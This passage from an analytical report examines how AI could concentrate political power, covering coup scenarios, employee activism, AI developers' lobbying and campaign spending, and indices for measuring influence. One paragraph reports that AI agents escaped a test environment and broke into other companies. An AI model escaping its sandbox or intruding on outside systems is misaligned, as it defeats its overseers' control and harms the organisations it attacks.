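### Why AI might not make it so easy

A plotter's opponents would also have AI. In 2026, no company kept the most dangerous abilities to itself for long. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late July, US officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

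A short lead might become more valuable if AI took over AI research. If research went ten times as fast, a company that was three months ahead would have a lead worth two and a half years at the earlier pace. Competition between companies also does little to restrain a head of state who already has sole control of the army, because that leader could use the second-best AI in the world.

Courts, legislatures and honest police officers could use AI too. A legislature could have it read every contract the government signs, and judges could use it to keep up with a president who issued unlawful orders faster than they could otherwise hear cases. How much this would help depends on who has the data and the money. Chinese police could use facial recognition against protesters because the state had the cameras and identity records, while the protesters had nothing comparable. But Beraja and colleagues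 cite several studies that found social media had helped protest movements, because anyone could use it. AI would probably favour governments when it depends on government data, but could help their opponents when it is cheap and widely available.

Robot armies would also need factories, spare parts, electricity and repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need much more technical progress before they can match people at every task. Armies are cautious about handing weapons to machines, though Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome this, especially during a crisis.

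It also argues that plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army, because small forces have often been enough. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But these coups worked because the rest of the army didn't stop them. About 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, and French troops put him back in office within days. Plotters with a few hundred robots would face the same problem in a country with a mostly human army. The danger would be much greater if they could also disable or mislead everyone else.

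Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that the necessary technology could arrive slowly, giving governments time to prepare. Forethought thinks that many dangerous abilities could instead appear at around the same time, once AI can improve itself. So far, they seem to be arriving at different times. AI is already very good at hacking. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Robots that could replace an infantry battalion seem much further off.

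If this pattern continues, AI will help an elected leader weaken a legislature long before it gives a general an army of machines. Slow AI progress would then give legislators more time to write rules, but it would also give a leader who wanted to remove checks one by one more time to do so.

### AI company staff as a check

For now, executives who wanted to misuse a powerful model would need help from engineers, and employees of AI companies have sometimes refused to cooperate. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

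However, employees sometimes use their power to protect the person in charge from oversight instead of restraining them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the board members who had voted to dismiss him were gone.

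The largest recent example of AI company employees acting together is "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement from July 2026. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon design their successors faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress if necessary, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan explains that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it, so employees want rules that apply to every company at once.

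The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

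The two letters aren't quite comparable, because the people who signed in 2024 were criticising their employers and many of those who signed in 2026 were agreeing with theirs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the later statement. Meta's chief scientist signed too, but on the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta had far fewer signatures than Anthropic despite being a much larger company. Its employees may have been less worried, but it is also easier to sign a letter when the boss has signed it. Nearly a quarter of all the signatories were anonymous, so some probably saw a risk in giving their names.

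Signing a statement is also much easier than disobeying an order. But the statement shows that employees of rival companies can organise quickly and in public, which would be useful if an executive or a president asked for something clearly illegal. It is weaker evidence that they would notice such a request if it looked like routine engineering.

Employees' influence also depends on the companies needing them. OpenAI's board gave in to its staff in 2023 because the company would have been worth very little without them. A mass resignation would do much less damage to a company whose models could do the research. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, though engineers still decide what to build and check the results, so they can refuse.

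## How is political power distributed among AI developers?

An AI company that wanted to escape oversight might have to overcome its rivals as well as its own staff. Rivals can warn legislators, pay for campaigns against the company's allies, or offer the government a replacement for its products. They are a much weaker check if one company has most of the political power.

So far, no AI company leads in every resource that brings political power. Meta spends the most on lobbying. OpenAI's president and one of its investors are the main funders of a large election group. OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of the strongest models, but run them mostly on computers other companies own.

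### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American ethics rules largely stop lobbyists from giving gifts to legislators, so lobbyists mostly offer them information. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) explains that lobbyists brief congressional staff, suggest definitions for technical terms, sometimes draft whole bills, and tell their clients which legislators might help. Companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

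| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 |
| Google | 13.10 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.20 |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But newer companies are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta outspent Anthropic by more than eight to one in 2025, but only by three to one in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.9m in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

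Other counts of lobbying spending give different totals. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62m in 2025 and Microsoft spent $10.1m. The totals probably differ partly because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries (Fortune, 2026), so counting only Google's main filing misses some of the money.

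Some totals may also count the same money twice, because a company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbying firms, which report those fees separately. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5m in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1m for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in most news reports add up to only $4.4m. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

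More importantly, the companies' lobbying totals cover much more than AI. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety and privacy, and Amazon on subjects from music licensing to satellites, while nearly everything in Anthropic's filings concerns AI. If a third of Meta's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 was about AI, Meta spent the same amount on AI lobbying as Anthropic.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that spending on AI lobbying alone was almost $130m in 2025. This is the total that outside lobbying firms earned from contracts whose filings mention AI or a related term, such as "robotics" or "smart glasses". It could be too high because filings don't divide fees by subject, so a firm that earned $60,000 for work on AI, taxes and tariffs would add the full $60,000. It could also be too low because it leaves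 out companies' in-house lobbyists.

Many of the clients in that count aren't AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1m, and a society of composers and music publishers spent more on them than Anthropic did. Both want to stop AI companies from using copyrighted music without permission. Lobbying on AI is partly a contest between industries, which AI developers don't always win.

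AI developers are also a small part of American lobbying. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33bn. The six companies in the table account for about 1.4% of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for about 0.1%.

The ranking in Brussels is similar. Companies that lobby the European Union declare a yearly budget in its Transparency Register. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up these declarations and found that the digital industry was spending about €151m a year, a third more than two years earlier. Meta spent the most, about €10m, while Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each spent about €7m. The budgets are the companies' own estimates, and like the American totals they cover far more than AI.

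### Who pays for election campaigns

AI companies and their investors have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main known funders | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | More than $75m raised | National AI rules in place of state ones |
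| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40m from Anthropic | More regulation; no freeze on state laws without federal safeguards |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65m set aside | State officials friendly to AI |

The figure for Leading the Future comes from WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). cainhillier reports a figure of more than $125m, which may include pledges. According to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026), Anthropic gave Public First Action $20m in February 2026 and another $20m in late July. The total is about 13 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. Google and Meta both contribute to a super PAC for California's legislative elections.

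According to Quartz (2026), the industry had committed at least $265m through super PACs by July, though much of that was still unspent. Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5m on congressional races by mid-July and committees linked to Public First Action had spent $16.6m, so the two sides were closer in spending than in fundraising.

The law restricts this money lightly. Super PACs can't give money to candidates, and they must name their donors. As a nonprofit, Public First Action must spend at least half its effort on something other than election campaigns, but it doesn't have to name its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's first $20m because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, so both sides' disclosed donations may be incomplete.

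Company totals also exclude what executives give personally. Brockman and his wife donated $25m to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That is more than eight times OpenAI's lobbying budget for the year. Reed Hastings, who sits on Anthropic's board, has given more than $20m to Democrats with his wife in recent years. Elon Musk is the most extreme case. His social media company X, which merged with his AI company xAI in 2025, spent only $720,000 on federal lobbying that year, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking of AI developers by lobbying. But Musk had spent over $250m helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections, and then ran the administration's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, from the White House.

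### Power without lobbying

Structural power is the influence a company has because others depend on its products, investment or expertise. A company with this power may not need to ask for anything, because officials already know what they would lose by upsetting it.

Revenue is a poor guide to structural power. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201bn for 2025, while OpenAI's was $13.07bn, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. But Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and a government could do without its AI models more easily than without the leading developers' models. Meta took in as much in eight minutes as OpenAI spent on lobbying all year. Either company could easily afford to lobby far more, so their lobbying budgets mostly reflect how much they think lobbying would help.

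Computing capacity is more concentrated than model development. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own huge data centres and rent computing power to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Amazon invested about $130bn in buildings and equipment (including its warehouses), Alphabet about $91bn and Meta about $72bn. Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic, as Microsoft is in OpenAI. Amazon's own models aren't among the strongest, but it has some influence over Anthropic, whose models are, as both a shareholder and a supplier of computing power.

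The ranking is different again for business use. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, which ranks first in lobbying, was far behind all three. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimate is a year old in a market that changes quickly. A company whose model handles hospital records or bank payments has an advantage that few lobbyists could provide, because a regulator who ordered it to stop would also disrupt its customers.

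Governments also buy AI developers' products, which can give the developers power over them. Suppose a tax office rebuilds its fraud checks around one company's model, and another office then proposes to fine the company. If the tax office could switch suppliers in two weeks, the company has little power over the finance minister, but if switching would take two years, the government may never impose the fine. The company's power therefore depends largely on whether officials keep a second supplier ready.

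AI developers also depend on the government. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes a dispute in early 2026 over what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline. Having one of the best products did not protect the company, and its staff rushed to Washington to negotiate.

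Promises of investment give companies another kind of influence. OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared with Trump the day after the 2025 inauguration to promote Stargate, a $500bn plan for data centres, and Trump moved to speed up permits. Nvidia stood to gain even more from a change in policy, because American restrictions on chip sales to China cost it an estimated $50bn. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to about $4.9m in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. Trump relaxed the restrictions in July and lifted them in December.

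*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* treats such changes as rewards for spending, but their timing alone doesn't show that spending caused them. Political influence is the difference an actor makes to what a government decides, and Trump may have wanted data centres and chip sales anyway. A company that wants what the president already wants will look powerful even if it has no effect on his decisions. The evidence of influence is strongest for Nvidia, because the government reversed an existing policy after Huang argued against it in person.

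### Expertise and the revolving door

Officials who write rules for AI need to know what the models can do, and the people who know best usually work for the developers. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, says that OpenAI worked with the White House on Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. Getting technical advice from OpenAI was sensible, but it was also risky because few people in government could tell when the advice also suited the company.

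Executives also advise the president directly. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Oracle's Larry Ellison, and Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen as members of the White House's advisory council on AI. Seats on the council are free and aren't counted in lobbying totals.

Staff also move between government and companies, taking their knowledge and contacts with them. cainhillier reports that 73% of Meta's in-house lobbyists once worked in Congress. Meta also hired the former top lawyer for DOGE, who lobbied the White House for the company (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist*, 2026). Anthropic also hires from government. Its filing for early 2026 named seven lobbyists (Anthropic, 2026). One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate,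 and another had left a congressman's office that January and had earlier worked at the Defense Department.

Such hires don't prove that anyone did a company favours while in office, but an official who hopes to work for an AI developer one day has a reason not to annoy any of them. This helps the whole industry without any company having to organise it. The influence a company gains from these hires can also depend on who is in power, since a former Biden aide is probably more useful to Anthropic under a Democratic president, and a former Trump lawyer more useful to Meta under a Republican one.

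### Where developers disagree

The clearest division is over state laws. Leading the Future wants a national approach to AI instead of state rules. Meta and OpenAI have also opposed state regulation, arguing that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow. The advocacy group Tech Oversight says Google, Amazon and Microsoft also want federal law to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress passes adequate safeguards first.

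They are similarly divided over safety rules. Given Anthropic's $40m, it was no longer true by 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as a supporter of stricter rules quoted by POGO complains. But even with equal spending, opponents of regulation would have an advantage, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and they can often win by blocking new laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

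Some of Anthropic's critics think it wants regulation to hold back its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, argues that a company benefits from rules that hinder its rivals. Large companies can afford safety tests and lawyers more easily than small ones can. But most of Anthropic's strongest competitors are as rich as it is or much richer, and rules on the most advanced models would apply to Anthropic first. The argument seems to apply better to rules that cover small companies than to rules limited to the most expensive models. A company's motive also matters less to the public than whether the rule is good.

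AI developers and their main chip supplier, Nvidia, disagree about chip exports. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Anthropic has publicly argued for strict controls. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists several bills on chip exports. It also lists "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Whatever it thinks about national security, an American developer has a commercial reason to limit Chinese competitors' access to chips and to its own models.

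These disagreements help legislators check what the companies tell them. If OpenAI tells a committee that a rule is unworkable, the committee can ask Anthropic whether it agrees. Legislators get much less help where the companies' interests coincide. Nearly all the developers want quick permits for data centres, plenty of electricity and government contracts, so people who live near a planned data centre can't count on a rival developer to speak for them. Most developers would also like to train models on copyrighted work without paying for each use. The music industry's lobbyists thought the administration had moved towards them on copyright during 2025, but in September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times*.

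The divisions are not permanent either. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and at the end of the month leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" weeks earlier. Agreement like this could make a dangerous race less likely, but it could also leave officials with fewer independent sources of advice.

### Chinese developers

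Chinese AI companies have much less freedom to oppose their government, and none could openly fund candidates against the officials who regulate them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8bn. Alibaba now makes some of China's best AI models. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private companies, and developers must submit public chatbots to a security assessment.

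Chinese AI companies still have some influence. In 2023 regulators dropped several of the harshest provisions from draft rules on generative AI after companies and researchers commented on them. Local officials need successful companies to meet their growth targets, and the police need suppliers of surveillance technology. This dependence gives the companies structural power, but the party can take it away from any one company much more easily than an American president could.

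Some Chinese developers also lobby in Washington. ByteDance, which makes AI models and founded TikTok, spent $8.3m there in 2025, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Congress had voted to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the law. Trump delayed enforcement several times and then brokered a sale to investors including Oracle and Andreessen Horowitz. ByteDance's 42 lobbyists may have helped TikTok avoid a ban. Its roughly 170 million American users also helped, because politicians did not want to anger them.

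Chinese companies therefore limit American developers' power in the market more than in politics. If a Chinese company took a large lead in AI, much of the resulting power would probably go to the Chinese state.

### Could the field narrow to one or two companies?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two could. Water supply is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under every street would be wasteful. If AI is a natural monopoly, competition among developers will not last, so it will protect people only temporarily.

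Training a model costs a great deal before anyone can use it, which is one feature of a natural monopoly. Two companies with equally good models would pay for training twice, while a single company serving the whole market would pay once. If training costs $10bn and running the models for all customers also costs $10bn, a monopoly would spend $20bn instead of $30bn, saving a third. If the market grows until running the models costs $100bn, a monopoly would save only about 8%. This percentage saving shrinks as AI use grows, unless training costs, which have risen very quickly so far, grow just as fast.

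A stronger reason to expect a monopoly is that a leading developer could use its AI to do research and keep extending its lead. Whether this happens depends on how quickly rivals can copy its methods. Suppose better AI would increase the leader's advantage by 10% a month, but copying by rivals removes 15% of it each month. The advantage then shrinks by about 6.5% a month. If the leader keeps its methods secret and copying removes only 5%, the advantage instead grows by about 4.5% a month and nearly doubles in 15 months.

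The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*. The industry's record so far supports them. Several companies have developed models of similar quality within months of each other. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers. A business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. A chatbot is also easier to leave than a social network, because it can be just as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one.

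Chinese developers have made a monopoly even harder to achieve by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. Once a company has downloaded such a model, neither Alibaba nor an American competitor can take it away. These models limit what a leading developer can charge for ordinary work.

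Open models do less to limit political power. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models, and a group that wanted to outwit a legislature or break into its computers would want the best model, even if its lead were brief. The developers or the Chinese government could also stop the release of new open models at any time. And most users of open models still need chips from Nvidia or a data centre from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a few companies could switch off dozens of developers.

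Governments could also reduce the number of AI developers. A president who feared China might merge the leading American developers into one project, as in the story of Apex AI, even if all of them could have survived in the market.

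## How could the concentration of political influence be measured?

If a president merged the leading American developers into one project, it would be obvious without statistics that power had become more concentrated. Smaller changes are harder to judge. For example, Anthropic's lobbying budget is catching up with Meta's. That could mean that influence is spreading to more companies, or just that Anthropic now pays lobbyists for influence it used to get through its reputation.

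Researchers can try to measure inputs, positions or outcomes. Inputs are what companies put into politics, such as money, lobbyists and meetings with officials. Positions concern who depends on whom, as when a ministry can't make its payments without one company's model. Outcomes are the decisions a government makes and how closely they match what each company wanted. Inputs are the easiest to count, but measuring outcomes comes closest to measuring political influence.

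### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition regulators measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, with each share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large ones. A market split evenly between two companies scores 5,000, while one split 90% to 10% scores 8,200.

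Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The 90–10 market has two companies, but its effective number is 1.2.

The same arithmetic works for lobbying. These are the shares of the six AI companies whose federal lobbying totals for 2025 appeared earlier:

| Company | Share of the six companies' spending | Share squared |
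|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36.1% | 1,307 |
| Amazon | 24.6% | 605 |
| Google | 18.0% | 324 |
| Microsoft | 12.9% | 166 |
| Anthropic | 4.3% | 18 |
| OpenAI | 4.1% | 17 |
| Total | 100% | 2,437 |

An HHI of 2,437 is equivalent to 4.1 companies of equal size. The score for the second quarter of 2026 was lower, at about 2,050, or 4.9 equal companies, mostly because Anthropic's share had more than doubled and Meta's had shrunk.

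In their 2010 merger guidelines, American regulators classed a market scoring above 2,500 as highly concentrated, and in 2023 they lowered the threshold to 1,800. The 2025 lobbying score falls between the two. But regulators chose those thresholds to predict when a merger would harm competition, and nobody has worked out what score would be dangerous for a democracy.

### Who counts as one actor?

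The HHI is much higher if companies that want the same thing count as one. On federal preemption of state AI laws, for example, Anthropic reportedly opposes the other five companies. Those five account for 96% of the spending, so the HHI rises to about 9,180, or 1.1 effective actors. All six want faster permits for data centres, so the HHI on that issue is 10,000.

Including the rest of the economy has the opposite effect. The six companies accounted for about 1.4% of all federal lobbying in 2025, so they would add less than half a point to an HHI for the whole country. This is the right comparison for judging whether AI developers can outspend everyone else. But it is reassuring only if hospitals, farmers and defence contractors would lobby against the developers, and most of them have no dispute with AI companies.

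In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Dinesh counted the bills that each company lobbied on in 2024 and, to separate AI from other lobbying subjects, picked out those with AI, algorithms or deepfakes in the title. These made up 7 of Amazon's 108 bills, 22 of Google's 103, 30 of Microsoft's 126 and 11 of Meta's 43, but all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

A rough estimate of AI lobbying in 2025 assumes that each company lobbied on the same mix of bills as in 2024 and spent equally on each bill. Meta would then have spent about $6.7m on AI, Anthropic $3.1m, OpenAI $3.0m, Google $2.8m, Microsoft $2.2m and Amazon $1.2m. Amazon would drop from second place to last, but the HHI would be about 2,160, close to the original score, because it doesn't depend on which company has which share.

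Bill titles are a crude guide to AI lobbying, since a defence bill can contain important rules on AI. By this count, Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, did no AI lobbying.

Of the two rival election networks, Leading the Future's had spent $23.5m on congressional races by mid-July 2026 and Public First Action's had spent $16.6m. This split gives an HHI of about 5,150, or 1.9 effective actors. If Leading the Future's side had spent $22m and Public First Action's $28m, the HHI would have been about 5,070, or 2.0 effective actors. Two effective actors who disagree probably check each other better than four who agree.

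That score covers only disclosed spending. If Leading the Future's side had also spent an undisclosed $20m, the true HHI would be about 6,000. The score also omits money that companies have set aside but not spent, which may influence politicians who don't want it used against them.

### Does market power bring political power?

Some critics of monopoly, such as the legal scholars Tim Wu and Lina Khan, argue that companies that dominate the economy also come to dominate politics, and that competition law should account for this. If they are right, a monopoly in AI would be a political danger even if its prices were low. *Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) tests the link between economic and political dominance with data on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017.

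McCarty and Shahshahani started with nearly a million lobbying reports, in which 42,066 organisations disclosed about $60bn of spending. Much of the work was matching names. One tobacco company appeared under 23 names, and counting each as a separate organisation would have made lobbying look less concentrated than it was. They then treated each organisation's share of spending as its share of political power.

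The HHI for all federal lobbying was 16, equivalent to 625 equal-sized lobbies. The biggest spender, the US Chamber of Commerce, accounted for less than 2% of the total. But spending was very unequal. The top 1% of organisations did 54% of it, more than the share of the country's wealth held by the richest 1% of American households. The HHI was low because that 54% was divided among about 420 organisations. The HHI also leaves out people who have no lobbyist, which is nearly everyone.

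McCarty and Shahshahani tested whether market power and political power are correlated by comparing the HHI of sales with the HHI of lobbying across sectors of the economy. They found no sign that lobbying was more concentrated in sectors where sales were more concentrated. If anything, it was less concentrated. Concentrated sectors also didn't spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, although in theory a few big companies should find it easier to cooperate than hundreds of small ones.

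The pattern was similar for individual companies. When a company's revenue grew by 1%, its lobbying grew by about 0.7%, so a company that doubled in size would spend only about 60% more on lobbying. The four biggest companies in a sector behaved much like the rest. On average, only 39 of the top 100 companies by revenue were also among the top 100 by lobbying.

Meta doesn't fit this pattern very well. McCarty and Shahshahani found that, within a sector, a company with 1% more revenue spent about 0.5% more on lobbying. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about 15 times OpenAI's, so it would be expected to spend about four times as much as OpenAI on lobbying. It spent nearly nine times as much.

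The study is good evidence against the idea that market power automatically becomes lobbying power, but we can't learn much from it about a monopoly in AI. Its sectors are very broad. The information sector includes phone companies, newspapers and film studios as well as internet companies, so one company could control the best AI models without the sector looking concentrated. Eight of the twenty sectors, including manufacturing, had no usable sales data. For the others, the data came from a census taken every five years, so McCarty and Shahshahani had to match each census to several years of lobbying data.

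They also acknowledge that competition between sectors may matter more than competition within them. A law that lets AI companies train on newspaper articles moves money from one industry to another, and the HHI of lobbying within either industry might not change.

### What lobbying budgets can't show

McCarty and Shahshahani discuss three difficulties with applying the HHI to lobbying. One is that companies may lobby separately for the same thing, perhaps to give the impression of wide support. Someone involved in the banking reforms of 2010 told them that several finance industry representatives had done this. They expect the problem to be small, because other research has found that only one or two groups lobby on most bills. But the problem is clearly not small for AI, given how much the score rose when companies that agreed on state laws were counted as one.

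Companies can also benefit from a rule without lobbying for it. If a start-up that wants weaker safety rules leaves the lobbying to Meta, spending will look more concentrated than the interests behind it.

Trade associations have a similar effect, because an association with hundreds of members counts as one lobby. McCarty and Shahshahani think this is correct, since the members have chosen to act together. That seems reasonable, but it is somewhat inconsistent with counting companies separately when they coordinate without an association.

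The most serious problem is that spending is not the same as influence. Farming accounted for only 0.3% of lobbying in the study, yet American farmers have kept their subsidies for decades. Perhaps farmers don't need to spend much because hardly anyone lobbies against them. An AI developer with enough structural power might not need to spend much either.

Lobbying can be an excellent investment for a company without giving it much control over the government, because a tiny change in a proposal's odds of becoming law is worth paying for when billions of dollars are at stake. McCarty and Shahshahani defend using budgets to measure influence by citing studies in which lobbying paid off. Companies that lobbied for a tax break in 2004, for example, saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying for it. But a study of energy companies that they also cite found that lobbying earned an average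 return of over 130% while only slightly raising a proposal's chance of passing.

Total budgets can also hide changes in what lobbyists work on. While Congress was debating Barack Obama's health reform in 2009 and 2010, lobbying on health rose sharply, but the organisations most affected didn't spend a noticeably larger share of the national total. They moved money from other subjects. Meta could do the same if Congress took up a strict AI law, and its total budget might barely change.

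### Measuring dependence

An HHI of market shares is a simple way to measure positions. The top three shares in Menlo Ventures' estimate of business spending on language models (40%, 27% and 21%) give an HHI of at least 2,770, or at most 3.6 effective companies. This is fairly close to the lobbying score, but Anthropic leads instead of Meta.

However, market share doesn't show how hard each product would be to replace. One contract that would take years to replace can give a company more power over a government than ten that would each take weeks.

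A better measure would be the number of essential public services that would stop if a given company withdrew its products, and how long each would take to recover. Officials could find this out through drills, such as running a benefits office on its backup supplier for one weekend each year, much as hospitals test their generators. The results would be useful even if nobody combined them into an index.

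No such test could measure dependence in the other direction, of AI developers on governments. For example, export controls led Anthropic to take models offline in June 2026.

### Voting power

Influence can be measured more exactly in boards and legislatures, because they have explicit rules about who can decide what. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed that a member's share of the votes can be very different from their share of the power. The six members of a county board in Nassau, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a proposal, and nothing could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change a result, and had no more power than the members with two.

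The Banzhaf index starts from every group of members that could win a vote. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without her. Her index is the number of groups to which she is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members.

The Shapley–Shubik index, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, is based on the order in which members come out in favour of a proposal. If they do so one at a time, a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which she provides the deciding vote.

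In 80,000 Hours' story, a fictional council ran American AI development, and the company Apex had three of its nine seats. If Apex's three members always vote together, the other six vote independently, and five votes win, Apex has a third of the votes but 45% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 43% on the Shapley–Shubik index. Each of the other members has between 9% and 10%. But if the other six also vote together, they always win and Apex has no voting power.

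Neither index would detect the effect of Apex's biased forecasts on the other members, since both depend only on the voting rules.

These indices are more useful for measuring power within companies' own boards and among their shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes, so on either index he has 100% of the shareholders' voting power. This would matter a good deal if Meta's models ever gave the company control over something a government needed.

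The indices don't fit lobbying, because no fixed amount of money obliges a minister to do anything. Meta and Amazon together did 61% of the six companies' lobbying in 2025, which would be a majority in a vote but doesn't guarantee them any policy decision. The indices also work less well for a legislature than for a small board, because they treat every combination of members as equally likely, while legislators mostly vote with their parties.

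### Comparing what companies wanted with what they got

Political scientists often measure outcomes with preference-attainment scores, which show how close a policy is to what each group wanted. Suppose a law could make companies wait up to 60 days before releasing a new model. One company wants no wait, another wants 60 days, and the legislature settles on 45. Each company's score is 1 − d/60, where d is the number of days between the wait it wanted and the wait in the law, and 60 is the largest possible difference. The company that wanted 60 days scores 1 − 15/60, or 75%, and the company that wanted no wait scores 1 − 45/60, or 25%.

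The second company may still have had all the influence. If legislators had planned a 60-day wait until that company talked them out of it, the company moved the law by 15 days and its rival didn't move it at all. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the legislators would have done if nobody had lobbied them. Preference-attainment scores also can't be used to calculate an HHI, because they aren't shares of a total. If every company wants the same law and gets it, they all score 100%.

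Dinesh, a student at Georgetown University, used a less formal version of this method. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a list of 30 policy goals that it published that July. Dinesh compared the plan with the suggestions of seven companies. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed to explore one. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental reviews, and the plan promised some. The plan also supported open models. Only Meta, of the seven, had argued for them, so Dinesh concludes that it probably had a strong influence on that part of the plan.

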